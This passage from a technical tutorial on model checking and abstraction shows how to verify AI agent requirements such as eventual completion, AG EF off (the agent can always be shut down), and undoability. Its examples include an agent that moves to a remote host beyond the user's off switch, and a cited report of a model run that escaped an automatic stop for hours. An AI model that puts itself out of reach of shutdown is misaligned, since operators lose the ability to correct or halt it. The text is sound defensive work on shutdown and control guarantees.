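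The abstraction satisfies AG EF off, but it doesn't follow that the agent does. A wrong "yes" like this is more dangerous than a wrong "no" because it comes with no counterexample for the verifier to examine. Must steps would make the "yes" sound, but D→O is only a may step.

### Exact abstractions, and why verifiers rarely use them

Requiring steps to match in both directions makes every result trustworthy. A simulation is a bisimulation if every starting state of the abstraction also has a partner among the real starting states, and every step of an abstract state has a matching step from each of its partners. Every abstract run then has a real counterpart, so the proof also works for E. Grumberg gives the result that two bisimilar systems satisfy exactly the same CTL* formulas, so both "yes" and "no" answers carry over from the abstraction to the agent.

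A bisimulation often can't shrink the system much, and it can't shrink the example agent at all. The states d and e can't share a group, because the agent can go off from d but not from e. No two of w2, w1 and r can share a group either. From w2 the agent can go off but can't finish at its next step, from w1 it can do either, and from r it can only finish. The states o and x each have their own label, so each of the seven states ends up in its own group.

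In 1994, Clarke and colleagues considered an even stricter kind of exactness, in which an abstract step requires a real step from every member of one group to every member of the other. They reported that in their experience it allowed very little simplification. Their method therefore uses over-approximations and certifies only universal requirements. The user chooses a small set of abstract values for each program variable, and a compiler derives the abstract steps from the program text.

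One of their examples was a circuit that multiplies two 16-bit numbers by repeated shifting and adding. They replaced one factor and the output by their remainders modulo 5, then did the same for 7, 9, 11 and 32. The remainder of a product depends only on the remainders of its factors, so the abstraction can still check the multiplication. The five remainders together determine the output, because no two of the five numbers share a factor and their product, 110,880, is larger than any 16-bit number. The verification took just under half an hour on a workstation of the time, while checking the same formulas without abstraction was impractical.

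The multiplier requirement included the claim that the circuit eventually signals that it has finished. The circuit's loop shifts the other factor to the right until it is zero. Clarke and colleagues left that factor as it was because its bits control the additions, so the abstraction kept the quantity that shrinks. If they had reduced it to a remainder as well, the abstract loop could have run forever, just as W W W … does. They also pointed out that a multiplier that reported an overflow every time would satisfy all of their first set of formulas. They ruled this out with a second abstraction that keeps only the approximate size of each number, which is enough to tell whether an overflow should occur in all but the borderline cases.

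Their largest circuit, with more than 10¹³⁰⁰ reachable states, was a pipelined arithmetic unit of the kind found in a processor, with 64 registers of 64 bits each. To check that it adds correctly, they distinguished only the three registers that hold the two inputs and the result, and grouped all the others together. They described a register's contents only as a, b, a + b or "something else". Because a and b were symbols with no fixed value, a single check covered every pair of inputs. Verification took just under six and a half hours of computing time. The largest such circuit verified in earlier work without abstraction had 8 registers of 32 bits and took about four and a half hours.

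### False alarms and refinement

When a universal requirement is false of the abstraction, no immediate conclusion about the system is possible, as Piribauer and Zschuppe (2026) note in *The Modal Logic of Abstraction Refinement*. The counterexample may be a run of the real system or one that exists only in the abstraction.

A small change to the example agent produces a false alarm for AG ¬forbidden. Suppose that the agent needs approval to work, has approval in w2, w1 and r, and cannot lose it. The model now also has a state y, in which the agent is working without approval, and the only step from y is y→x. No step leads into y, so the agent still never takes a forbidden action. But y has the status "working", so it joins the group W, and y→x gives the abstraction a new step W→X. AG ¬forbidden is now false of the abstraction, with the counterexample W X X X ….

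*Counterexample-guided Abstraction Refinement*, by Clarke, Grumberg and colleagues, describes an automatic way to deal with such results. The method follows the counterexample through the real system, tracking every real state that could be at each position. Here the only real starting state in W is w2. Its next states, w1 and o, are both outside X, so no real state is left and the counterexample is a false alarm.

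The false alarm occurs because W contains both w2, which the agent can reach but which has no step to X, and y, which has a step to X but which the agent can't reach. To remove it, we must put w2 and y in different groups, which we can do by splitting W by approval into {w2, w1, r} and {y}. The group {y} is not a starting state and no step leads into it, so the abstraction can no longer reach X. AG ¬forbidden is therefore true of the refined abstraction, and so of the agent.

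A program that isn't told to split by approval can choose a worse split. Clarke and colleagues proved that finding the split with the fewest new groups is NP-hard, so there is probably no efficient method for it. Their program uses a shortcut, which groups the states that are neither reached nor dangerous, here w1 and r, with the dangerous ones. If we treat each state of the example agent as a single unit, this splits W into {w2} and {w1, r, y}. The same alarm then comes back one step later, through w1. A second split removes w1 from the group, and a third removes r. The program ends up with four working groups, while splitting by approval needs only two.

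The extra groups separate w2, w1 and r, so the abstraction can no longer work forever. AF (done ∨ off) then becomes true of it, and we can certify that requirement as well.

The program can also refute looping counterexamples such as W W W … directly. W has three members in the original agent, so a real run that stayed in W for four states would visit one of them twice, and the agent could repeat that stretch forever. It is therefore enough to check whether a real run can stay in W for four states. It can't, because the agent is done after w2, w1 and r. The paper's own example is a traffic light that goes from red to green to yellow and back to red. The abstraction merges green and yellow into "go", so it can stay on "go" forever, although the real light always returns to red.

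If the real system is finite, the process of checking, finding a false alarm and splitting states has to end, because a finite set of states can only be split finitely many times. Clarke and colleagues tried it on a Fujitsu multimedia processor design that Fujitsu's engineers had already simplified by hand. Two leading model checkers failed to verify this design. Their program abstracted away 144 of the design's roughly 350 variables, refined the abstraction three times, and found a previously unknown bug.

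Refinement of this kind doesn't help with AG EF off, because it starts from a formula the abstraction fails, and the abstraction satisfies this one. It still does after the three splits above, since d and e are still together in D. Refining without a counterexample may not settle such a formula either. Piribauer and Zschuppe show that for some systems there are CTL formulas they call switches. Any finite abstraction of such a system has one further refinement that makes the formula true and another that makes it false.

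The refinement method is also difficult to apply to agents built on language models. Grumberg lists among its assumptions that the real system's steps are available to compute with, and nobody has a list of those steps for a language model. A developer can replay a counterexample by putting the agent in the same situation, but good behavior on the replay doesn't show that the counterexample was a false alarm, because the agent may act differently from one run to the next. The developer only knows the alarm is false if something other than the model's own behavior rules the run out, such as a permission check in the surrounding software.

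### Two conditions that are easy to miss

Condition 2 of simulation requires partners to have the same labels, which is easy to violate when grouping states. Suppose the example agent could step from w1 to x, and we group o and x together as "no longer running" and label the group "off". AG ¬forbidden is then true of the abstraction, although the agent can take a forbidden action. A group must therefore be labelled forbidden if any of its members is.

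The rule is reversed for labels that must occur for the requirement to hold. A group may count as "done" only if all its members are done. If w1 and d share a group that counts as "done", AF done is true of the abstraction as soon as a run reaches that group, even though the agent may still be in w1 with work left.

Grumberg describes models that handle both cases by recording p and ¬p as separate labels. If p is true of some members of a group and false of others, the group gets neither label, so the abstraction can't establish p or ¬p for it. Clarke and colleagues, in the refinement paper, allow only groupings in which each basic fact the requirement mentions is either true of every member of a group or false of every member. Suppose an agent can run shell commands and must never delete the backups. The group "runs a command" is then too coarse. Some commands delete the backups, so the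 whole group would count as forbidden, and the verifier has to split it by what the commands do.

The other condition concerns executions that stop. The proof for A matches the steps of an infinite run, and a system that halts may have no infinite run to match. Suppose the move to the remote host can crash the example agent. We model this as a step from w1 to a new state c, which has the label "working" and no step out. We group c with r and keep w2 and w1 in groups of their own. All three conditions for a simulation still hold, because c has no steps for the abstraction to match. The group {r, c} has a step to D because r has one to e, so AF (done ∨ off) is true of the abstraction. But the real agent can crash in c, and then it is never done or off.

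Adding a step from c to itself fixes this. The group {r, c} then has a loop too, so AF (done ∨ off) is false in the abstraction, as it should be. Piribauer and Zschuppe require every state to have a next state. *Skeleton Abstraction for Universal Temporal Properties* (2021) applies the preservation theorem to Petri nets, which can deadlock, so the method first converts their state graphs into Kripke structures.

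This mistake is less of a risk for safety requirements. According to the RWTH Aachen slides, any violation of a safety requirement appears in a finite beginning of an execution, and every finite beginning of a real execution has a match in the abstraction, even if the system can halt.

One might want to check that an agent never gets stuck. Written as AG EX true, "in every reachable state, some next step is available", this requirement is partly existential, and the abstraction can hide a stuck state by grouping it with one that can move. Clarke and colleagues warned about this in 1994 and recommended proving the stronger claim that the system makes progress. We can also check the original requirement by labeling every state without a next step "stuck", giving it a loop to itself, and requiring AG ¬stuck. This formula is universal, so an abstraction can certify it, as long as a group with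 one stuck member counts as stuck.

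## Requirements that the agent eventually finishes

The four-state abstraction could not certify AF (done ∨ off), because its run W W W … never leaves W. A verifier could drop that requirement and keep AG ¬forbidden, which the abstraction does certify, but an agent that idles in w2 forever would also satisfy AG ¬forbidden.

A second requirement has to make the agent eventually reach a goal. *Neuro-Symbolic Injection of LTLf Constraints in Autoregressive Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2026), for example, requires a learned agent on a grid to avoid cells with bombs and to reach a goal cell, written G ¬bomb ∧ F goal.

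Without such a requirement, an attacker can also succeed by planting text that tells the agent to stop. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026) describe CaMeLoT, a tool that checks an agent's plan before the agent carries it out. They wrote seven faulty versions of a plan for handling a security alert. In one, the agent never isolates the compromised machine, and in another, it opens a ticket but never resolves or escalates it. CaMeLoT caught all seven. A simpler checker that examined each call separately caught only one, as they had expected, because it has nothing to examine when a call never happens.

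AF (done ∨ off) also has a loophole, because an agent can satisfy it by switching itself off immediately. AF (done ∨ command), where "command" again marks a shutdown order, closes this loophole. The example agent goes off only when the user switches it off, so we can keep the simpler formula here.

### Setting a deadline

The example agent meets a stronger requirement, AF≤3 (done ∨ off), which requires it to be done or off within three steps. Its longest stretch of work is w2 w1 r, and the third step takes it to e. The deadline makes the requirement a safety property, but one that the idle agent fails, so a deadline can stand in for "eventually".

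A monitor can therefore give a definite verdict. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses the rule that a program must close every file within five seconds of opening it. The monitor's verdict on a file that stays open is "pending" for five seconds and "violated" after that.

Adding a deadline doesn't make the requirement easier to certify. Any model that meets AF≤3 (done ∨ off) also meets AF (done ∨ off). The four-state abstraction fails the weaker formula, so it also fails the stronger one. Counting the steps would again require a separate group for each working state.

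Merging steps in the model also makes any bound on the number of steps unreliable. Suppose the verifier treats the trip to the remote host as a single step from w1 to e. The model is then always done or off within two steps, while the real agent may need three. A proof of a plain "eventually" remains valid, provided the merged steps always come to an end.

Ordinary software can enforce a deadline, whatever the language model does. *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (2026) proves that its loop of drafting and criticism halts within a fixed number of rounds, even if an adversary writes the drafts. The proof needs only that a counter goes up by one each round and that nothing can disable the check on it. The paper had to drop a stronger claim, that the process is a contraction, which would have implied that the drafts converge.

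Liu (2026) proves a similar theorem in *$\lambda_A$*, a formal language for describing agents, under the explicit assumption that every call to a model or tool returns. Without that assumption, an agent limited to 20 steps could still run forever if one call hung. Liu also examined 835 agent configurations from GitHub. Of these, 88 had neither a tool for finishing nor any other way to stop. Another 95 had a limit but no explicit way to finish, so the configuration provided only for cutting the agent off. These counts come from configuration files alone, and developers sometimes put the missing settings in code, though Liu estimates that fewer than 5% of the 88 are false positives.

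### A quantity that runs out

A ranking function gives each state a number such that every step taken before the work is over lowers the number. One for the example agent is:

| State | Rank | Possible next states, with their ranks |
|---|---|---|
| w2 | 3 | w1 (2), o (0) |
| w1 | 2 | r (1), d (0), o (0) |
| r | 1 | e (0) |
| d, e, o | 0 | the agent is already done or off |

Ranks are non-negative whole numbers, so they cannot fall forever. The agent must therefore reach rank 0, where it is done or off. The state x needs no rank because the agent never reaches it, so this proof of progress relies on the earlier proof of AG ¬forbidden.

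*Analysis of CTL Properties* (Urban, 2024) gives a rule that produces these numbers. To prove AF p, the rule gives rank 0 to every state where p is true. Any other state gets a rank one higher than the highest among its next states, once they all have ranks. A state from which the system could avoid p forever never gets a rank, and AF p is true exactly when every starting state gets one. For programs with too many states to list, Urban's analysis computes ranks as formulas over the program's variables. It may fail to find a rank that exists, but it never assigns one wrongly.

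The abstraction can use ranks without storing them. In *Verification by Augmented Finitary Abstraction*, Kesten and Pnueli first add a progress monitor to the real system, which observes the system without changing its behavior. In the version presented in Pnueli's *Using Abstraction to Verify Arbitrary Temporal Properties* (2008), the monitor records after each step whether the rank fell, rose or stayed the same. The abstraction then drops the rank but keeps this record, along with the condition that if the rank falls infinitely often, it must also rise infinitely often. Every real run meets this condition because the rank is a whole number that can't go below zero, so it can't keep falling without rising again.

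In the example, the real steps behind W→W are w2→w1 and w1→r, and both lower the rank. The rank would fall forever and never rise on the run W W W …, so the model checker discards it. All other runs from W reach D or O, so AF (done ∨ off) becomes true without splitting W. The result carries over to the agent because the discarded run matches no real run.

Splitting groups cannot work for some programs. Pnueli's example subtracts 1 from a whole number until it reaches zero, with an idle instruction after each subtraction. Its runs can be arbitrarily long, yet all of them end. A model with finitely many states and no extra condition cannot have both properties. With the monitor, two groups for the number, "zero" and "positive", are enough. The idle instruction leaves the rank unchanged, which is harmless because the subtractions keep lowering it.

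Monitors also save the verifier from having to find a single quantity that proves the whole run finishes. Suppose an agent works through a list and may try each item up to five times. The number of tries left falls during an item but goes back up at the start of the next. One monitor can track the tries left and another the items left, and the model checker combines them: the number of tries left can keep falling forever only if it also keeps rising, it rises only when an item is finished, and the items run out. When a monitor is missing, the failed check helps to find it. Pnueli follows the looping counterexample through the real program. If it returns to exactly the same state, the violation is real. If it reaches a different state that the abstraction puts in the same group, the real program hasn't looped, and the verifier looks for a quantity that fell along the way.

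Kesten and Pnueli proved that the method is complete, meaning that whenever a system meets a requirement written in linear temporal logic, some monitor and finite abstraction can be used to prove it. Someone still has to find the monitor and abstraction, and language models can help because a wrong suggestion does little harm. In *Ranking Function Generation with LLMs for Termination* (2026), a model proposes a ranking function for an ordinary program by writing assertions into its code, and a separate check determines whether they hold.

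For an agent that runs on a language model, the hard part is finding a quantity that the model cannot increase. The number of items on a to-do list doesn't work if the agent can add items. The number of steps left under an enforced limit always works, so the surrounding software can provide a ranking function by enforcing a step limit.

### Assuming that progress happens

Now suppose that an attempt at the last item can fail, which gives w1 a step to itself. The real agent then has the run w2 w1 w1 w1 …, so AF (done ∨ off) is false of it. No ranking function exists, and no sound abstraction can certify the requirement. The verifier can certify it only if it assumes that the agent doesn't keep failing forever.

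These are called scheduling fairness assumptions, and they come in two strengths. Under weak fairness, the system eventually takes any step that stays available from some point on. Under strong fairness, it eventually takes any step that is available again and again, even with interruptions. The difference matters if, for example, the item needs a tool that keeps going down and coming back, because weak fairness then doesn't guarantee that the system ever handles the item.

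For the example agent, we can assume that if attempts fail infinitely often, then steps that lower the rank occur infinitely often. The monitor must then record failed attempts too. On any endless run inside W, either the rank falls infinitely often or attempts fail infinitely often, and by the assumption the rank falls infinitely often in both cases. This is impossible because the rank never rises, so no such run exists and the abstraction certifies AF (done ∨ off) under the assumption. Assuming directly that the abstraction's step from W to D eventually happens would be easier, but that is what we wanted to prove.

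The weak point is whether anything makes the assumption true. In an operating system, the scheduler, a separate program that engineers can inspect, makes it true by giving each process its turn. When a learned model chooses the next action, no comparable mechanism exists unless somebody builds one.

One substitute for proving that every run finishes is proving that the agent finishes with probability 1. *The 4/$\delta$ Bound* (2025) models a language model working with a verifier as a series of stages, each of which succeeds with probability δ on every try. The process then finishes with probability 1, after an average of 1/δ tries per stage. This result depends on δ being constant, but an agent that sees its own failed attempts may repeat them. If the chance of success is 1/2 on the first try, 1/4 on the second, 1/8 on the third and so on, the agent has a 29% chance of never succeeding,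 even though every try could succeed. Even with a constant δ, the transition system still contains the endless run, so the result doesn't prove that every run finishes.

Another substitute is software that pushes the agent toward progress. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that adjusts a learned policy's action probabilities while it runs, so that a robot keeps returning to required places. An operator can strengthen the adjustment, for instance when the battery is low. Liveness is hard to enforce because no finite history violates it, so the shield computes in advance, from a map of possible moves, which steps count as progress. Nobody has such a map for an agent with open-ended tools. Anand and colleagues note that working without one would require abstractions that over-approximate for safety and under-approximate for liveness, and they leave this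 to future work.

Restricting what the agent can write is sometimes enough to guarantee that it finishes. CaMeLoT works on plans that a language model writes in restricted Python. Its model of a loop doesn't track the number of rounds, so after any round the loop may either continue or end. A plan that goes through ten messages always ends, but the model includes a run that never leaves the loop, and "eventually done" is false on that run. The verifier could safely assume that every loop ends, because the restricted language excludes arbitrary "while" loops. As before, this requires that every call returns.

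A fairness assumption can also limit waiting without specifying the limit. *Finitary Fairness* replaces a fairness condition with the union of the safety properties it contains, which amounts to assuming that some limit on waiting exists. Every fair scheduler with finitely many states satisfies this assumption, and it simplifies termination proofs because whole-number ranks always suffice.

### Episodes that end

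Most agents work in episodes, which end when the agent finishes or when a limit stops it. De Giacomo and Vardi study LTLf, a version of LTL for finite runs, in *Linear Temporal Logic and Linear Dynamic Logic on Finite Traces*. LTLf has the same formulas as LTL, but F p means that p holds at some state up to and including the last, and G p means that p holds at every such state. X p is false at the last state, since nothing follows it. Dantas and colleagues use these finite-run meanings to define when an agent's plan meets a requirement, because a plan is a finite sequence.

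With a step limit, F done is either true or false at the end of each episode, and the log shows when the agent failed to finish. Nobody could observe that an agent never finishes if its run had no limit. The software must label a run that hits the limit "stopped" rather than "done", so that the log records the failure. The limit guarantees F (done ∨ stopped), but F done still depends on the agent.

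Some formulas change meaning when runs are finite. On infinite runs, GF check_in requires the agent to check in infinitely often, but on finite runs it is true exactly when the agent checks in at the last state. FG check_in means the same thing there. To require regular check-ins, a specifier has to say when they are due, such as immediately after every tool call.

A finite record can also come from a run that was still going when somebody stopped watching. Eisner, Fisman and colleagues, in *Reasoning with Temporal Logic on Truncated Paths*, distinguish three ways to judge such a record. The weak view gives the requirement the benefit of the doubt, the strong view demands conclusive evidence, and the neutral view treats the record as complete, as LTLf does. Amjad, van Glabbeek and O'Connor (2024) discuss a fourth, LTL3, which answers "true" or "false" only when no continuation could change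 the answer, and "?" otherwise. Consider a record of 50 steps in which the agent has neither finished nor taken a forbidden action:

| Way of judging | F done | G ¬forbidden |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral (the run is over) | false | true |
| Weak | true | true |
| Strong | false | false |
| LTL3 | ? | ? |

If the software ended the run for good at step 50, the neutral row applies and the agent has failed its task. If a tester stopped recording at step 50 but the agent may continue to step 500, the answer is "?". The two logs can be identical, so each log needs to include the reason it ends.

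Eisner and colleagues compare a truncated run to a hardware reset, which cancels whatever the circuit still had to do, and they judge it by the weak view. A user who switches off the example agent halfway through its work likewise cancels the rest of that work. The formula AF (done ∨ off) includes "or off" so that an agent doesn't fail its requirement by letting itself be stopped.

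## Requirements that it always remains possible to shut down or undo

AF (done ∨ off) allows a shutdown but doesn't require that one be possible. An agent in state r meets this requirement by finishing on the remote host, where the user's switch can't reach it. AG EF off rules this out because it requires every reachable state to have some path to shutdown. Grumberg describes such formulas as combining universal safety (the outer AG) with existential liveness (the inner EF).

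The example agent fails AG EF off because no path leads from r or e to o. If the developers install an off switch on the remote host, this adds the steps r→o and e→o. Every state that the repaired agent can reach then has a step to o, so AG EF off is true.

### Why no formula about single runs is equivalent

The earlier comparison of d with e showed that no requirement on runs is equivalent to AG EF off, but it relied on the two states having the same label. The repaired agent gives a proof that works however much detail the labels record. Deleting r→o and e→o gives back the original agent and creates no new runs, so any LTL formula true of the repaired agent is also true of the original. AG EF off is true of the repaired agent and false of the original, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it. ∎

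Removing behavior from an agent can violate the requirement that it always remains recoverable. For example, developers might apply a security patch that closes the network port used by the off switch. Every "never" requirement that held before the patch still holds, because the patch only removes behavior, but the agent may no longer be recoverable.

Lamport (1998), in *Proving Possibility Properties*, points out a partial way around the limitation. For any one system, there is a formula about its runs that is valid exactly when the system can always reach a given condition. The formula expresses that every finite beginning of a run can be continued in a way that the specification allows and that reaches the condition. It therefore has to contain the system's specification, and it changes when the system does.

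### One abstraction for two different agents

The four-state abstraction wrongly satisfies AG EF off because the model checker uses the step W→O for r and D→O for e, although neither r nor e has such a step.

| Abstract step | Members that can take it, original agent | Members that can take it, repaired agent |
|---|---|---|
| W→O | w2, w1 | w2, w1, r |
| D→O | d | d, e |

The repair adds concrete steps that map to two existing abstract steps, so the original and repaired agents have the same abstraction. Any method that uses only this abstraction must give the same result for both, so it cannot certify the repaired agent without also certifying the broken one.

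To tell them apart, a verifier needs the must steps, which every member of a group can take. The original agent's abstraction has only three: D→D, O→O and X→X. The repaired agent's abstraction also has W→O and D→O.

### May steps for "all", must steps for "some"

Dams, Gerth and Grumberg (1997), in *Abstract Interpretation of Reactive Systems*, keep both kinds of step in one model. They evaluate A along the may steps, which they call free, and E along the must steps, which they call constrained. For AG EF off, the method goes as follows:

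1. List the may steps. Include any step that you can't rule out.
2. List the must steps. Leave out any step that you can't prove for every member of the group.
3. Mark each group whose members are all off. Then mark each group that has a must step into a marked group, and repeat until there is nothing left to mark.
4. Follow the may steps from the starting groups. If every group you reach has a mark, the agent meets AG EF off.

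To see that this is sound, take any state s that the real agent can reach. Every real step has a may step, so step 4 reaches the group of s, and that group has a mark. If it got the mark through a must step, s has a real step into a group that got its mark earlier. The state it arrives in has a real step into a group marked earlier still, and so on. The rounds of marking run out, so the agent arrives at a group whose members are all off. ∎

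When in doubt, the verifier adds may steps and omits must steps. Both choices can only make it harder to certify the requirement.

For the original agent, step 3 marks only O. Step 4 reaches W and D, which are unmarked, so the check fails. The result is "unknown" rather than a refutation. To refute the requirement, we'd need a state that the agent can really reach and from which no may steps lead to O, but both W and D have a may step to O.

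The verifier can then split W and D according to where the agent is running. W becomes {w2, w1} and {r}, and D becomes {d} and {e}. The only may step from {r} goes to {e}, and the only one from {e} goes back to {e}. Since the may steps include every real step, an agent in r or e can never be shut down. This doesn't yet show that the agent can reach r, because the step from {w2, w1} to {r} is only a may step. Tracing that step in the real agent, as in counterexample-guided refinement, gives the path w2 w1 r, so the violation is real.

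The finer model also certifies that the original agent can be shut down as long as it stays on its own machine, because the groups {w2, w1} and {d} both have must steps to O.

For the repaired agent, the original four-state model is enough to certify AG EF off. Step 3 marks O, then W and D. Step 4 reaches only these three states, because no may step leads from them to X, the one unmarked state.

Must steps can also fail to certify requirements that hold. Suppose the developers make a smaller repair that adds only e→o, so the remote host obeys the switch once the work is done. The agent still meets AG EF off, since r leads to e and e to o. But W has no must step to O, because r has no step there, and none to D, because w2 has no step there, so the answer is again "unknown". Splitting W by location solves this. So does a refinement by Dams and colleagues, which lets groups overlap and allows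 a must step to lead to a larger group. Every member of W can step into the combined group of D and O, since w1 and w2 can go to o and r can go to e. Every member of the combined group can then step to O, so W gets its mark without a split.

Dams and colleagues proved their result for the modal μ-calculus, a logic that can express everything in CTL*. If a formula is true of the abstraction when evaluated in this way, it is true of the system, whatever mixture of quantifiers it has. Unlike a bisimulation, the abstraction can be as small as the verifier likes, but it may establish neither a formula nor its negation. Dams and colleagues also proved that, under some technical conditions, no other sound abstraction with the same groups establishes more requirements than theirs.

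For an agent built on a language model, the must steps are difficult to prove. Nobody can show that the model could stop in every state of a group, given all the texts its memory might contain. The surrounding software is easier to reason about. If it checks a stop flag before every call to the model, there is a step to "off" from every state in which the software controls the agent, whatever the model writes. In the example, the software no longer controls the agent once the agent reaches r.

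### Naming the way back in advance

Lamport's method for proving that something is always possible doesn't use abstraction. In one of his examples, a system has two integers, x and y, which both start at 0. At each step the system changes x by 1 in either direction or, if x is 0, changes y by 1 in either direction. On many runs y is never 17, but it's always possible for y to become 17. To prove this, Lamport chooses only the steps that move x toward 0 and, once x is 0, the steps that move y toward 17. From any state, a system that kept taking only these steps would eventually reach y = 17, because each step reduces the sum of x's distance from 0 and y's distance from 17 by one.

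This turns "some continuation works" into "this continuation works", which is a universal claim. Lamport proved that the method is complete, meaning that if something is always possible, some choice of steps proves it. This result assumes that one can prove the necessary facts about single steps.

Developers can do the same for shutdown by writing a recovery procedure. For the repaired agent, the procedure might cancel access to the remote host, wait for running calls to end, and then stop the local process. Developers then prove that, from every state the agent can reach, every run of the procedure ends in "off". An ordinary over-approximation can certify this.

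The proof must also show that the procedure can start from every reachable state. Lamport observes that requiring one particular action to be always available is a safety property. We can label each state where the action is available "can halt" and require AG can_halt. A group of states may have this label only if all its members do, so for a one-step procedure the label carries the same information as a must step.

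Requiring a written shutdown procedure that always works is stricter than requiring AG EF off. If the request to cancel access sometimes times out, EF off still holds because other attempts succeed, but the procedure has to handle the timeout. The stricter requirement is useful to an operator because it comes with instructions. However, if the procedure doesn't always work, the verifier can't conclude that the agent can't be shut down, since there may be another way that nobody wrote down.

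### Putting a deadline on the response

Lamport argues that proving something is possible is useful as a test of the model. If a system displays what a user types, it seems enough to prove that q appears on the screen only if somebody typed it, and that it does appear if somebody did. But a model should also allow every event that the real system can't prevent, such as a user pressing q. A proof that q can always be pressed shows that the model allows this event.

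For shutdown, the same reasoning favors the bounded-response requirement AG(command ⇒ AF≤k off). But this reasoning assumes that the system can't prevent the command. A word processor can't stop anyone from pressing a key, but the example agent can move to a host with no switch. For such an agent, checking AG EF off gives us information about the agent as well as the model.

A bounded-response requirement, such as OpenAI's 35-second limit on halting model output, is universal, so a verifier doesn't need must steps to certify it. The Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026) describes this limit as part of OpenAI's statement *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on November 18, 2026.

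凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room stops a job. The monitoring system sends the job's identifier to Control Room. The next time the job requests model output, the inference engine checks whether it still has permission, and rejects the request if somebody has marked the job as stopped. The 35-second delay comes from a layer that caches permissions, and OpenAI is trying to shorten it.

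The engines also refuse every request while Control Room is down. Refusing by default is a good way to build must steps, because losing contact with the controller then leads to "off". A remote host could have repaired the example agent in the same way, by running it only while fresh permission kept arriving from the user's machine.

A deadline for shutdown is worth having even if shutdown always remains possible. In September 2026 an automatic stop at OpenAI didn't fire, and the run continued for about two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand (TechSpot, *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026).

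Bounded response doesn't cover states where no shutdown command arrives. Deadlines in seconds also introduce a possibility requirement again. Some models enforce a deadline by not letting the clock pass it. If the agent in such a model can't shut down, the clock gets stuck at 35 seconds, and "off within 35 seconds" is never violated. To rule this out, the verifier has to prove that time can always advance, which Lamport singles out as an important possibility property of real-time specifications.

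### Undoing what the agent did

An undo requirement has the same form as a shutdown requirement. If "clean" marks the states without any effects of a mistake, the requirement is AG EF clean. Many agent platforms save checkpoints that can return the agent to an earlier state. If the model's states contain only the agent's memory and files, each state has a step back to a clean checkpoint, and the method with must steps certifies the requirement.

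The result would be wrong for an agent that sends email, because this model groups two different situations, "nothing sent yet" and "restored after sending". The group may count as clean only if both situations are clean. Once the states record which messages have been sent, no step leads from "sent" back to "not sent", so AG EF clean is false.

*DART* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem in agents that divide their work into subtasks. In its example, one subtask of a scheduling assistant reads three people's calendars and proposes meeting times, and another picks a time and sends the invitations. The assistant then finds that the calendar data were out of date. Its software can reset the calendar subtask and run it again, but the invitations have already gone out, possibly for a time that the new run won't propose. The software was allowed to do this, yet the outcome doesn't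 correspond to any correct history of the task.

DART is a system that decides whether such a restore is acceptable. It first identifies which subtask failed, and then considers only the saved states of that subtask. To count as a recovery point, a state inside the subtask has to meet four conditions:

- The system can still tell which subtask the state belongs to.
- The subtask had completed what it hands over to others at that point.
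- Running again from there doesn't reopen other subtasks.
- The policy on outside effects permits going back past that point.

DART also rejects a restore if a later subtask has already used the failed subtask's output and committed its own work. It picks the most recent saved state that passes all the checks, or reruns the whole task if none does.

Yang and colleagues tested DART on navigation, scheduling forms and diagnosis, with language models running the agents and failures injected on purpose. These are the median numbers of actions that the agent had to repeat when later work depended on the failed subtask:

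| Domain | Rerun the whole task | Restore the start of the failed subtask | DART |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigation | 18 | failed | 1 |
| Scheduling forms | 29 | failed | 1 |
| Diagnosis | 16.5 | failed | 2 |

DART's advantage is specific to these cases. On ordinary failures, it repeated as many actions as simpler ways of restoring part of a task. The checkpoint restore in LangGraph, a framework for agents, failed in the scheduling case with committed work, but it succeeded in the other three comparisons and never repeated more actions than DART.

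In a separate audit of 47 recovery events, DART allowed 35 restores and blocked 12, seven because of outside effects and five because of dependencies. The audit found no unsafe restores and no unnecessary blocks. With only 35 restores, an unsafe rate of up to about 8% would still be consistent with that result. DART relies on people to describe the subtasks, their inputs and outputs, and which effects are irreversible, and it handles only failures that the software can detect. If nobody has recorded that an invitation can't be unsent, DART won't block a restore on that basis.

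Yang and colleagues say that rerunning the whole task is always safe. That seems too strong for their own example, because a rerun doesn't recall the first invitations either. The rerun is safe only if the new invitations replace the first ones or somebody cancels the first ones.

A saved state can be a bad place to resume even if nothing has left the machine. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) describes an agent that saves an approved version of a document, then saves an experimental edit that fails a required check. When a later tool call fails, restoring the newest checkpoint brings back the rejected edit. Zhang and Liu use "recoverability" for the ability to choose a starting point that the evidence supports, together with a permitted next action, or else to hold back. The next action matters because a failed tool call may already have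 changed something outside the machine, and retrying it could repeat the change. Approvals can also expire, so a checkpoint that was once a good place to resume may no longer be one.

In four deterministic tests and 20 paired tests with files, Zhang and Liu showed that a system can restore a file exactly and finish the task successfully after resuming from a version that the rules excluded. They supplied the rules and checks themselves, so the tests show that this mistake can occur in a run with a good result, but they don't measure how often agents make it. "The agent never resumes from an excluded version" is a safety property, and a record of the run shows the breach at the moment of resuming, while a check of the finished document can miss it.

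Zhang and Liu's rules sometimes require the system to stop, so they don't guarantee that the agent can always resume. Zhang and Liu therefore want tests where the system has to continue as well as tests where it has to hold back, because a system that always stopped would pass the second kind. They also require a limit on repeated recovery attempts, which gives the verifier a quantity that runs out, the number of attempts left.

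If an action cannot be undone, the requirement has to apply before the action. "The agent sends nothing before approval" has the same form as the earlier rule about publishing, so an ordinary over-approximation can certify it. This requirement provides no way to correct a mistake after sending, so preventing mistakes depends entirely on the quality of the approval.

### What "possible" leaves open

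AG EF off doesn't constrain how likely the agent is to shut down. An agent that obeys each shutdown command with a probability of one in a thousand, and otherwise carries on, satisfies AG EF off but has about a 90% chance of still running after a hundred commands. Must steps don't change this, since they show that every state in a group has a step to "off", not that the agent will take it.

The formula also doesn't specify who has to act. In the example agent, the steps to o happen when the user flips the switch. If we removed the switch and let the agent decide when to turn itself off, the transition system would be the same, and so would every result in this section. A route to "off" may need several parties, for instance an operator who asks for the remote account to be closed and a hosting company that agrees. AG EF off is true if it always remains possible for all of them to do their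 part, even if one of them never would. Whether the operator can shut down an agent that resists depends on who controls each step, which a plain transition system doesn't record.

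## Requirements about who can bring something about

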